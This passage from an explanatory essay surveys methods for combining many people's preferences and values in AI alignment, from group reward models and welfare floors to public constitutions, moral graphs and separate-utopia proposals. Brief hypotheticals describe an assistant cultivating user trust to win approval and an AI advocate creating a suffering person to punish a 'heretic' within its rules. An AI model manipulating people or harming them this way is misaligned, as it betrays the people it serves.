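Developers can also keep track of who made which choices. They can sort people into groups, by demographics or by the pattern of their choices, and fit a reward model to each group. Or they can fit a few reward models that together reproduce how people's choices were split. The AI can then show several answers, pick the model that best suits the user, or choose a model at random for each reply.

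Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the guarantee for Nash learning to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. Their method trains only one model, whereas fitting a separate model to every combination of 20 overlapping groups could take about a million. They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, giving the method one simulated comparison per person and using other ratings to measure the results. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

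The method requires developers to choose the groups beforehand and the AI to have information about which groups each user belongs to. It also can't settle disputes over a shared outcome, such as what to do with the region. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation, even where it is possible, may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

If people split evenly between two answers, a single comparison per person can't show whether everyone is nearly indifferent or two groups feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart, given some assumptions about how preferences relate to the answers' features. How long people take to choose may also show how strongly they feel.

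### Protecting the worst-off

When everyone has to share one outcome, developers can maximize the utility of the worst-off group. With the residents' raw numbers, this produces a lottery worth 8.3 to each of them, with a five-in-six chance of the mixed plan and a one-in-six chance of farmland. If the AI first rescales everyone's utilities from 0 to 1, the lottery has a 68% chance of the mixed plan and a 32% chance of wilderness, the same as under Kalai and Smorodinsky's bargaining rule. Maximizing the lowest utility therefore requires a common scale, and it imposes even a large loss on everyone else if that gives the worst-off group a tiny gain.

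A softer version sets a minimum for each person and maximises total utility above it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to calculate the result. They describe each option by a list of features and each person by how much that person values each feature. They summarise all the AI's choices as an *impact*, a list of how much more or less of each feature those choices deliver than choosing at random would. A person's welfare is the sum of the items in the impact, each multiplied by the value that person puts on it.

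The set of all possible impacts is convex with flat sides, so linear programming can find the best impact. Developers choose everyone's starting weights and minimums. The method then calculates how much extra weight to give anyone who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

The same calculation works for lotteries over the three plans. With equal weights and the raw numbers, the AI chooses wilderness, for a total of 30. If Ana and Ben must each get at least 5, the best lottery has a 62.5% chance of the mixed plan and a 37.5% chance of wilderness. Chloe then gets 17.5 and the total falls to 27.5. Requiring this minimum is equivalent to raising Ana's and Ben's weights from 1 to 1.25, where the mixed plan and wilderness score the same.

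Wojtowicz and colleagues compared three ways of combining 2,387 people's choices between language-model answers: maximising total welfare, ordinary pooled training, and following a randomly chosen person. Under all three, some people were worse off than if the AI had chosen at random. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare fixed this, but average welfare fell further as the minimum rose. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's.

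They also measured how much total welfare is lost by following a randomly chosen person:

| Choices about | Average size of the majority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 83% | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | 80% | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 76% | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 71% | 41.8% |

These figures are relevant to ordinary RLHF because, under the researchers' assumptions, a pooled model gives each person the same welfare as they would get from a system that picks a random labeller for each question and copies their choice. This is compatible with the Borda result because the two results apply to different ways of choosing answers. A model behaves on average like a random labeller if it chooses answers with the probabilities its scores imply, but it picks the Borda winner if it always gives the highest-scoring answer.

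If the list of features leaves out something people care about, the minimums don't protect it. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the developers who set the weights and minimums also gain power over everyone else. They point out that developers who use ordinary RLHF already have this power, since they decide who labels the data.

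## Combining stated values and principles

When someone picks one chatbot answer over another, the choice doesn't show why they preferred it. Researchers can instead ask people what they value, or which principles an AI should follow, and combine the replies. An AI can apply a stated value to situations nobody has voted on, but someone has to interpret words like "fairness" or "security", which people understand differently.

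### Finding the closest group position

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each say how important wildlife is compared with farm income, from 0 (only income matters) to 1 (only wildlife matters). Ana says 0.1, Ben says 0.2 and Chloe says 0.9. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the group number *s* that is closest to everyone's own:

choose *s* to minimise (*w*₁|*x*₁ − *s*|^*p* + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *s*|^*p* + …)^(1/*p*)

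Here *x*₁ is the first person's number, *w*₁ is that person's weight, and *p* is a setting of 1 or more. The method is called ℓp-regression. A higher *p* makes one large distance count for more than several small ones. With equal weights, the three residents get these results:

| *p* | Group's number | Distance from Ana | From Ben | From Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 |
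| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

At *p* = 1 the group adopts the middle person's number, and at *p* = 2 it adopts the average. As *p* grows without limit, only the largest distance matters, so the group adopts the number halfway between the lowest and highest. Goertzel left the same setting unspecified in coherent aggregated volition.

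Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian. Those names fit only if people lose out in proportion to their distance from the group. If a tenth of a point matters far more to Chloe than to Ben, minimizing total distance may not minimize total loss.

Weights matter less as *p* rises. Tripling Chloe's weight moves the group from 0.2 to 0.9 at *p* = 1, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 at *p* = 2. At *p* = ∞ it has no effect, and neither would adding any number of new residents who agreed with Ben, but a single new resident with a more extreme view than Ana's or Chloe's would move the group. A high *p* therefore also rewards exaggeration. If Chloe says 1 instead of 0.9, the group stays at 0.2 when *p* is 1, but moves from 0.5 to 0.55 when *p* is infinite.

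The full method also combines people's views about what each value requires. For example, people in Western cultures show respect at a funeral by wearing black, while some Asian cultures favour white. Each person rates an action against a value on a scale from 1 (promotes it) to −1 (violates it). The method then finds the group ratings closest to these individual ratings, separately from the importance of each value.

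Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, applied this to survey data from 34 European countries. They compared religiosity with permissiveness, using the share of a country's citizens who called religion important as its preference for religiosity. A result above 0.5 means that Europe as a whole puts religiosity first:

| *p* | Every country counts equally | Countries count by population |
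|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

Germany, France and Britain all lean towards permissiveness, so weighting countries by population reverses the result at *p* = 1. At *p* = ∞ the result is halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, and the other 32 countries don't affect it.

The researchers meant this only as an illustration, and the inputs have a flaw that would matter in real use. The survey figures already combine the answers of people who disagree, much as a pooled reward model does. A country where half the people are devout and half are not scores 0.5, which the method treats as indifference between the two values.

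The other case used individuals, residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân who in 2020 divided 100 points among six energy policies and gave reasons. From these answers, researchers estimated how each of 795 people ranked five values. At *p* = 1, cost-effectiveness and protecting nature tied for first, ahead of leadership, cooperation and self-determination. At *p* = 2, cost-effectiveness alone came first. At *p* = ∞, all five values tied at third, the middle place. This reduced the largest gap between any resident's ranking and the group's from three places to two, but a ranking that ties every value can't guide a decision.

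The method did worse at combining people's views of which values were relevant to which policy. Each person's record had a 1 where they linked a value to a policy and a 0 otherwise. The most common link, between leadership and a policy of letting the municipality take charge, appeared in 45% of records. Since no link reached a majority, every link scored 0 at *p* = 1, meaning that no value was relevant to any policy. At *p* = ∞ every link scored 0.5. Only the average, which gives the share of people who made each link, was informative.

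### Choosing the setting

Someone has to choose *p*, and the choice can decide the result. Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest plotting how far the result for each *p* is from the results at the two extremes. The two distances were equal near *p* = 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. Officials can use the plot to see which extreme they are closer to, but not to determine where they ought to be.

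Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, offer more practical guidance, using the example of cities that let residents vote on part of the budget. They recommend *p* = 1 when turnout is high and representative, and *p* = ∞ when a decision matters most to a minority, such as whether to replace stairs with ramps. They suggest a value in between when some groups vote less than others. In Paris, only about 6.5% of residents took part in the 2023 vote, and research on such schemes has found that low turnout favours wealthier people.

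The last two recommendations assume that the people who need protection have unusual values. A high *p* helps the person whose values are furthest from everyone else's, who might be a wheelchair user or might equally be someone who thinks the city should spend nothing on access. It would not help poorer residents whose values are close to the average. If the problem is that too few of them voted, giving more weight to those who did is a more direct remedy.

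Abia Alonso and colleagues also warn against averaging opposite interpretations. Some people think security requires gun control, and others think it requires owning a gun. If half the public rates gun control at 1 for security and half rates it at −1, the average is 0, a view nobody holds. They suggest splitting the value into "public security" and "personal security", so that people can disagree openly about which matters more. Alternatively, researchers could group people with similar interpretations and produce several value systems instead of one.

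A compromise on values may also fail to produce a compromise on decisions. Suppose the AI drains the marsh whenever the importance of wildlife is below 0.45. It would drain the marsh using either Ana's or Ben's own number, but at *p* = 3 the group's number is 0.46, so it leaves the marsh alone. Abia Alonso and colleagues propose, but haven't yet built, a method that chooses the group values whose decisions differ least from those each person's own values would produce. For a single yes-or-no decision like this one, minimizing the total number of disagreements would amount to a majority vote.

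### Judging which value is wiser

Averages and majorities don't account for the possibility that some people have learned something about a situation that others haven't. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman try to capture this learning in a *moral graph*, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given context.

They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing, and cares about for more than practical reasons. When you pick a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, whether it is open is a practical matter, but caring whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation reflects a value. This definition distinguishes values that share a name. For example, one person who values honesty pays attention to how strong her evidence is, while another pays attention to whether his words feel true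 to himself.

The process has three steps:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should answer a difficult question. It turns the answers into a card that lists what the participant attends to.
2. A language model writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser, and can answer "not sure". If a majority agree, the graph gets a link from the old value to the new one.
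3. PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, scores the values. A value scores well if people judge it wiser than other values that also score well.

The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and politics. Participants chose one of three questions: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6th used. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle among the judgments.

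On the homework question, for example, participants judged it wiser to spark a child's curiosity than to instil discipline, because both are meant to produce a sense of achievement and curiosity does so better. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family life, which they saw as a different goal. When participants saw where their own value had been placed, 89% thought its position was fair.

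The graph may also identify expertise without anyone choosing the experts. Sixty participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and their most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, that value rose in the PageRank scores but fell slightly in a plain vote count. This is promising, but it is one value on one question, and only 22% of those sixty conversations produced it.

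The high approval figures are harder to interpret, because GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the stories. The researchers told it to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants. Showing some people the same move in reverse would help reveal how much of the agreement came from the storytelling.

A deeper problem is that the interview can drop the claims that would cause conflict, as happened in one published example. A participant began by saying that abortion is murder. The chatbot asked her several questions about her own life and faith, then produced a card saying that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot told her the card was only about her own values, and she accepted it "only with fellow Christians".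 The chatbot then thanked her and recorded the value, without her claim that abortion is wrong for everyone.

Klingefjord and colleagues would reply that slogans often hide a value that other people can share. That is sometimes true, but this participant's objection was part of what she valued. Klingefjord and colleagues also accept that some disputes are about who wins, and that the graph can't settle these. If nobody thinks Chloe's concern for herons is wiser than Ana's concern for farm families, or the reverse, the graph has no link between them and doesn't help the AI decide what to do with the region.

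### A constitution written by the public

In *constitutional AI*, developers write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. Those judgments replace many of the human comparisons in ordinary preference training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to supply the principles.

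The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI. On Polis, a website for large online discussions, participants could propose rules for a chatbot and vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on other people's. The researchers started the discussion with 21 example rules. After they removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't implement, 275 rules remained. Participants cast 38,252 votes.

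The researchers then sorted people into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by *group-aware consensus*:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

One rule scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that supports it, as Nash's bargaining rule multiplies people's gains. A statement that one group rejects therefore can't score well. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement supported by 98% of A and 50% of B has 82% support overall but scores only 0.49. A statement supported by 80% of each group has 80% support overall and scores 0.64.

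To match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. The lowest score among these was about 0.72. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this is still a kind of majority rule. It is a demanding kind, since a score of 0.72 requires at least 72% support in each group. But the method protects only minorities that are large and distinctive enough to form their own group. If the 5% of people who find a rule intolerable are spread across both groups, their opposition barely lowers its score. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four, which would have been below the researchers'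 cut-off.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. More of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

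On political questions, though, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to take sides more often. That isn't necessarily a failure, because people may want a chatbot to be impartial even when they aren't. Training a model to reflect the public's opinions could therefore go against what the public wants from it.

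The experiment can't show that the model follows its constitution, because the researchers had no direct way to measure this. *C3AI* (2025), a later work on writing and testing constitutions, noted that nobody had investigated how closely such models follow particular principles. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

Vagueness makes that gap more serious. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that rules such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities" rank highest because nobody can object to them. Ana, Ben and Chloe might all vote for "The AI should respect both people and nature". The statement would get a perfect score without settling the choice between farmland and wilderness.

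### Ethical theories as hypotheses

Another approach asks people which ethical theory they support. Researchers treat each theory like a scientific hypothesis and give it a *credence*, a number that normally means how probable someone thinks a claim is. For a whole society, they can use the share of people who back the theory. Each theory rates every action, and the AI picks the action with the highest weighted sum:

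score of action *a* = *c*₁*t*₁(*a*) + *c*₂*t*₂(*a*) + …

Here *c*₁ is the credence in the first theory and *t*₁(*a*) is its rating of the action. This is Harsanyi's formula with theories in place of people, without the bargaining of the parliamentary model. As with any weighted sum, a theory that assigns enormous stakes to an action can decide the outcome even if few people support it. Popularity is also different from probability, since a theory doesn't become more likely to be true when more people believe it.

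In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that credences should depend on the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may soon need. 60% of people support utilitarianism, which favours saving the insulin, and 40% support a rule that robots must help anyone in immediate danger, which favours saving the patient.

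The case for the insulin depends on a prediction that the blockade will last, and the robot has little time or computing power to check it. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply utilitarianism's credence by a reliability of 0.1 when the robot rates saving the insulin. This lowers it from 0.6 to 0.06, while the rule's credence stays at 0.4. Rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for the rule. When the robot rates saving the patient, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 because it can easily predict what that will achieve.

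In the example, saving the insulin has a value of 1 under utilitarianism, and saving the patient has a value of 3 under the rule. The alternative has a value of 0 in each case. Saving the patient scores higher even without the adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6. But if its value under the rule were 1, saving the insulin would score higher before the adjustment, by 0.6 to 0.4, and saving the patient would score higher after it, by 0.4 to 0.13.

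Using different credences for different actions can make the robot reject what every theory recommends. In a second example, both theories prefer saving the insulin:

| | Rating of insulin | Adjusted credence | Rating of patient | Adjusted credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Theory 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The second theory has a reliable rule for rescuing patients but relies on the same doubtful prediction about insulin. Its credence therefore rises when the robot considers the patient, so the robot chooses the patient. This violates the Pareto condition, and Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of such methods can violate it too.

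They argue that the violation is acceptable because it is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within the parts of the data reverses in the total. At the University of California, Berkeley, women once had a lower admission rate than men overall because more of them had applied to departments that were hard to get into, even though they had the higher rate in most of the largest departments. The comparison seems to work against their conclusion, because the overall rate at Berkeley was misleading. This suggests that the robot should trust what each theory recommends over the weighted sum.

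The result also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's ratings, it still rates the insulin higher by the same amount, but the insulin now wins by 1 to 0. Szabo and Modgil would need to show that the theories share a meaningful zero point. We still have good reason to doubt the theories' agreement, because both rely on the same weak prediction about the blockade. But the robot could account for that directly by lowering its estimate of how many lives the insulin will save.

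### Missing answers and people who aren't sure

Few people can state all their values on request, so each method needs some way to treat silence and doubt:

| Method | Someone gives no answer | Someone isn't sure |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp-regression, in the Dutch study | A value they never mention counts as irrelevant | A middling number looks like a firm view that two values matter equally |
| Moral graph | Other people's judgments decide the links | "Not sure" doesn't support a link |
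| Collective Constitutional AI | Polis estimates a group's support from those who voted | "Pass / Unsure" lowers a statement's score as much as "Disagree" |
| Credences in theories | No rule for people who support none of the theories | They can divide their support between theories |

Missing answers are common. In the Polis experiment, participants voted on average on only about one in seven statements. Estimating the missing votes from those of similar people is risky, but it is better than the Dutch study's approach, which treats a resident who forgot to mention nature the same as one who thinks it is irrelevant.

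Credences are the most natural way to represent doubt. Someone who finds one theory slightly more convincing than another can report 0.6 and 0.4 instead of picking one. But averaging the reports, like pooling comparisons, hides whether a society is undecided or split into two confident camps. This matters because more time to think might settle the question for undecided people, while confident camps would need a compromise.

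Szabo and Modgil suggest that an AI could help people who are unsure by talking through the choice with them. In their example, Sally leans towards the holiday with the smaller carbon footprint, and her AI assistant reminds her that she has preferred good-value hotels in the past. She replies that she will hardly be in the hotel this time, so the assistant learns when each value matters to her as well as which one she chose. The abortion interview shows how this kind of conversation can go wrong, because an AI that helps people put their values into words can also change what they say.

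## Alternatives to one combined objective

Instead of building an AI around everyone's combined values, some philosophers and AI researchers would have people agree on a few principles, give each person a separate domain, or build AIs that simply take orders. Defenders of combining values can ask whether these proposals avoid deciding how much Ana, Ben and Chloe each count, or only move that decision somewhere else.

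### Principles that everyone can accept

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed aligning AI with principles that people can accept as fair even while they disagree about morality. He argued that designers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and put it into an AI. Even if somebody found it, evidence and argument wouldn't persuade everyone else, so the AI would impose some people's values on the rest.

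One alternative is to look for principles that people already agree on. The philosopher John Rawls used the term *overlapping consensus* for cases where people accept the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, and others because they see these rights as a contract between citizens and the state, or as a proven way to reduce harm.

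The citizens in Mongin's example also wanted their bridge for different reasons, but their expectations conflicted, so some would regret it once it opened. By contrast, a priest and an atheist can both still support a ban on torture after seeing how it works. Gabriel requires that people still endorse the principles after living with them.

A consensus on rights gives an AI more guidance about what to avoid than about what to aim for. It would rule out poisoning the river for Dan, but it wouldn't settle the choice between farmland and wilderness. Rights to food, housing and health care would give more guidance, but they have less support around the world. Vaguer principles attract more agreement than they deserve. A 2019 review of 84 ethical guidelines for AI found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but disagreement about what these words require.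 Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and few came from Africa or from South and Central America.

A right can protect Dave from losing everything, however many people would each gain a little from his loss. Fixed weights can't guarantee this in a weighted sum, because designers would have to keep raising Dave's weight as the number of people who gain increased.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

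Gabriel also considers Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. He thinks they would want AI to be safe and to leave people some control. More tentatively, he suggests they would want it to benefit the worst-off most.

Harsanyi had already used a similar thought experiment to defend utilitarianism. As Neuman (2026) explains in *Justice After Identity*, anyone who has an equal chance of being each person, and who maximises expected utility, will choose the highest average. Giving priority to the worst-off takes a further assumption. Suppose someone knows only that she will be Ana, Ben or Chloe, and has to choose one of the three plans:

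| What she compares | Farmland | Mixed | Wilderness | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, raw numbers | 6.7 | 8.7 | 10 | Wilderness |
| Average, each person rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.33 | Farmland |
| Worst-off resident, raw numbers | 0 | 8 | 0 | Mixed plan |
| Worst-off resident, rescaled | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | Mixed plan |

The veil hides who she is, but it doesn't tell her how much risk to take or how to compare Ana's life with Chloe's. Her equal chance of being each resident works exactly like an equal weight. Somebody also has to decide who she might turn out to be. If she might be a heron, or a child born in 2150, she has more reason to protect the marsh. (Rawls meant his principles for a society's basic institutions, not for single decisions about land, but an AI that runs the whole region is close to being an institution.)

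Critics also doubt that anyone can reason from behind the veil. A rich woman who imagines being nobody in particular still draws on a lifetime of being rich, and someone who sets aside his race may also set aside what he knows about racism. Neuman wonders whether a language model could do better, since it has no class, race or childhood and has learned from many people's writing. But the model might only average that writing, which would give the most weight to whoever wrote the most, or it might repeat the moral vocabulary that its developers rewarded.

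Gabriel also suggests that people discuss and vote on an AI's most basic rules, leaving the details to somebody else. Unlike a thought experiment, a vote shows that people have actually endorsed the rules. But Gabriel acknowledges that the familiar voting paradoxes may return. Someone also has to decide whether individuals or countries vote. In the region, Ana and Ben could simply vote for the principle that the majority's favourite plan wins.

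People who would never accept each other's weights may still accept a list of things that no AI may do to anyone. They would then need weights only to choose among the remaining options.

### Rules for each job

One set of principles may not suit every AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the people affected by each kind of system negotiate standards for its role. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow the rules of the road. Ana and Chloe can agree that it must stop at a red light even if they disagree about how much farms matter compared with herons.

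Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preference training already works more like this than its name suggests. Developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it would improve the rater's own life. Going with the majority can be a bad way to combine such judgments. If most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope, the model may learn to repeat it, so it can be better to ask the people who would be harmed. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but there is a case for giving copyright holders a veto.

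Someone who favours weighted sums could call these unequal weights, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could accept that description. They accept combining people's judgments to find out what a standard requires, but they reject making the combined preferences the AI's goal.

Their standards for a general assistant are modest. Suppose Chloe asks her assistant whether to sell her land. It shouldn't assume that what she wanted in other situations is what she wants in this one. If the choice is hard, it should help her understand both options without pretending to know which is better. It should let her values change without manipulating them, and it should refuse to help her salt Ana's fields. None of this requires a common scale for Ana's and Chloe's utilities, because the assistant serves one person within limits that protect everyone else.

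Leaving someone's values alone is hard. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences through the technology they use. For example, a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. An assistant that talks to Chloe every day may change the numbers in her row of the table. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern that influence so that people's values change in ways they would endorse on reflection. The influence is also a problem for anyone who adds up utilities, because an AI could raise the total by making people easier to please.

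Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think nobody should aim to build a single, very powerful autonomous AI that works out everyone's preferences and maximises the total. They would prefer many AIs that serve different purposes under negotiated rules. Planning for the whole world takes enormous amounts of information and computation, and markets can sometimes do the same job with exponentially less. Developers also answer to investors and governments, so they have little incentive to build an AI that serves everyone impartially. Trying to build one would concentrate immense power, and its creators' values would probably take precedence.

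A utilitarian can accept much of this. People can judge an AI by total welfare without making the AI calculate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. If markets and traffic laws produce more welfare than central planning, a utilitarian should want AIs to respect them. The political argument is harder to answer, but it is mainly about what people should and will build. If one system becomes dominant anyway, rules negotiated for many limited systems may not specify what it should do.

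People may also fail to agree on the rules. An AI could then follow the rules they would have agreed on if they had negotiated, or each side could run its own AI, provided this does little harm to others. Neither option helps much in the region, where residents disagree about a shared outcome and there may be no single agreement they would have reached. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that in such cases people will at least agree on minimum safety standards.

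They also suggest a stricter test based on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's work: an AI's goals should be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Ana and Ben could reject wilderness because it gives them nothing, and Chloe could reject farmland for the same reason. That leaves the mixed plan, which resembles the compromises that most participants chose in Moore and colleagues' experiments. But Chloe gets 20 fewer points from the mixed plan than from wilderness, while Ana and Ben each get 8 more. Nobody can call her objection unreasonable without comparing her loss with their gains.

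### Is there a correct weighting to find?

*The Specification Trap* accepts Berlin's view that values have no common measure. It argues that no weighted comparison of them could be correct, because "there is no right weighting to know".

The claim that no correct weighting exists is stronger than the claim that nobody knows it. If a correct weight for Chloe exists, an AI can give each possible weight a probability, and it may be worth leaving the marsh alone while people think further. If none exists, people can't discover one by thinking further, and nobody can criticise the AI for using the wrong one.

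Incommensurable plans are different from tied plans. When Chloe's weight is exactly 0.4, farmland and the mixed plan tie, so one extra sack of wheat makes farmland the better choice. If the plans have no common measure, the sack improves farmland but still doesn't make it better than the mixed plan. However, the extra sack also won't settle the choice for someone who merely doesn't know the right weight. So neither her hesitation nor centuries of argument about liberty and equality are evidence that Berlin is right.

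Something will happen to the marsh whichever view is correct. *The Specification Trap* accepts that an AI could leave the plans on the Pareto frontier unranked. But to act, the AI must apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. Written principles don't avoid this, because telling an AI to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what it should do when the two conflict. Asking people how they want conflicts settled doesn't avoid it either, because they disagree about that too.

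If the AI chooses the mixed plan, it acts as if Chloe's weight were between 0.4 and 0.8, though it may not have used such a weight, and the weight may not be right. But choices that imply different weights can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the AI takes 3 points from Chloe to give Ana 1, and later takes 2 points from Ana to give Chloe 1. Ana ends up 1 point worse off and Chloe 2 points worse off than if the AI had left them both alone. By Critch's theorem, if people share the same beliefs and the AI can randomise, a policy that avoids all such waste maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

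This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI can do without trade-offs. It doesn't refute Berlin, because it shows only that the AI's choices should be consistent, not that any one set of weights is correct. A country needs a voting age even though no age is uniquely right. If weights are like that, it matters even more who sets them and whether people can change them later, since nobody can defend them by saying they are the true ones. (The theorem also assumes that each person has a utility function, which Chloe doesn't if she can't compare the plans herself.)

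*The Specification Trap* attributes the problem mainly to values that developers fix in advance. For example, developers might train an assistant to get people's consent, defined as explicit approval, before it acts. Over the years, users come to trust the assistant and approve things they would once have refused. They have still consented by the original definition, but the assistant may have cultivated the trust that led them to approve. Retraining it periodically only replaces one fixed set of values with a newer one. The paper calls for AIs whose understanding of values keeps developing through their dealings with people, though it acknowledges that this may not be achievable. It describes fixed specifications as adequate for many limited tools that people supervise.

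Staying open to revision is sensible whether or not values are weighted, since people can revise weights too. But that openness doesn't settle what to do with the marsh this spring, and draining it can't be undone.

### A world for each person

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes that superintelligent AIs run a simulated world for every person, so realistic that nobody could tell it from the real one. Each world would follow one person's extrapolated values, so nobody would have to compromise. Ana could have endless farmland and Chloe endless marsh. People could visit each other, share a world and later separate (a "divorce"), and undo actions they regretted.

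This suits people who care mainly about their own experiences. But Chloe may want real herons to survive, and a simulated marsh does not help them. Yampolskiy suggests that people should probably forget they are in a simulation, which would hide this loss from Chloe but not remedy it.

Separation in the real world also has drawbacks. Suppose the AI divides the region into three equal parts, and each resident's enjoyment depends on how much of the whole region is used as they like. Ana and Ben farm their parts and Chloe leaves hers wild. Ana and Ben get 6.7 each and Chloe gets 10. The mixed plan would give Ana and Ben 8 each and Chloe 10, so dividing the land makes the farmers worse off without benefiting Chloe.

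In 2004, Yudkowsky considered an AI based on individual wishes. He accepted that people might eventually choose one, but thought it would be a mistake to start there because it is a "one-way hatch". People who share a decision procedure can use it to give everyone a separate domain, but then they have no procedure for changing the ground rules, such as who counts as an individual and how the domains may affect each other. The programmers would have to get those rules permanently right on the first attempt. If they added a way to amend the rules, they would have to say how many people must agree, which is again a collective decision rule.

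The case of children shows why the ground rules matter. Yudkowsky worries that infants may not want to grow up, and that people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease may not want what others would call help. Society could require every six-year-old to grow up before choosing a future, but that rule would come from other people's values, and he isn't certain those values are right. A later civilisation might think it tyrannical to make infants become ordinary adults, and a collective procedure would at least let that civilisation change the rule.

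In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) would combine separate utopias with a few universal rules. An AI advocate represents each person's extrapolated wishes, and people can pool their resources. The rules forbid unwanted torture and using one utopia as a weapon against another. Roko argues that most human conflict comes from living close together, so people in separate worlds would need little policing. Much of the remaining conflict would become a simpler negotiation over how to divide resources.

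In the discussion below the post, Cederborg describes how an advocate could hurt someone without breaking these rules. Bob believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate may create new people only if they would consent to existing, and it may not torture them. So it designs a version of Steve who feels a duty to exist and who suffers because of how his own mind works. The real Steve regards this person as himself and is horrified.

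Roko replied that other AIs could enforce the rules, and that Bob's advocate needn't know Steve exists. Cederborg answered that enforcement doesn't help when no rule forbids what the advocate does. Cederborg also argued that hiding Steve would mean erasing Bob's memories of him and of every conversation about him, which would make it harder to work out what Bob wants.

Roko also suggested that anyone could block something in another person's utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses. Both sides' resources would then be destroyed. Cederborg pointed out that ten people with modest needs could use this to wipe out nine people they disliked. If everyone starts with an equal share, the ten would destroy nine of their own shares and live comfortably on the tenth. Roko wanted to ban empty threats, but this wouldn't stop the ten, who would be willing to carry theirs out. Roko admitted having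 no fully satisfactory answer to people who want a say over other people's utopias.

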